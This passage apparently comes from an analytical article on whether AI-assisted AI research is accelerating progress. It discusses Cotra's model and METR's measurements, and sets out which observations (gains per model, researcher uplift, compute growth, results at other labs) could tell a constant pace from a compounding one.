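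Cotra's third step also implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find and AI stops becoming more helpful, progress will slow from twice the old pace back towards the old rate. A one-off tenfold speed-up of researchers gives only a temporary boost. AI must keep becoming more useful just to hold progress at a constant pace, even though that sounds like the cautious forecast, and its usefulness must grow faster still for progress to compound. Someone who expects AI's usefulness to level off soon should therefore forecast a slowdown.

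### What would tell the curves apart

The size of the gains is the most direct test. On a hypothetical index where a year of progress at the old pace is worth 15 points, a constant doubled pace would gain 7.5 points in three months, while a pace that starts doubled and then doubles every six months would gain 9. That difference is too small to settle the question when a change in the analysis can move METR's ratio from 1.1 to 2.9. After a year the gains would be 30 and 65 points, which would largely settle it, but most of the time for acting on the answer would have passed.

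Other observations could help sooner:

- **The time between models.** Ord's suggestion of tracking generation times would help here. But if each model arrives sooner and improves less, the company may only be dividing the same progress into smaller steps.
- **The usefulness of AI to researchers.** In Cotra's model it has to keep rising just to maintain the current pace. Experiments that compare people working with and without the newest models would measure this better than emoji votes.
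- **Results outside easily graded tasks.** A loop that speeds up AI research in general should improve the choice of experiments, as well as the speed at which agents carry them out.
- **The same acceleration at other companies.** If several companies near the front all show it, catching up can't be the explanation.
- **The growth of computing power.** If companies start adding chips faster, a faster rise in scores will say less about the feedback from AI.

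None of these is decisive on its own. Hiring could shorten the intervals between models, for instance, while a deliberate pause, such as the waiting period Amodei recommends, would lengthen them even if the underlying feedback grew stronger. An analyst would therefore have to compare the gain per model as well as the gain per month.

Outsiders can test only the public models, as Kinniment and colleagues did for METR's update of 20 November. After METR's assessment appeared, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of development, including how it stands relative to its policy. If that analysis includes a score and an internal date for every model since 2024, other researchers could fit their own curves and update them every few months.
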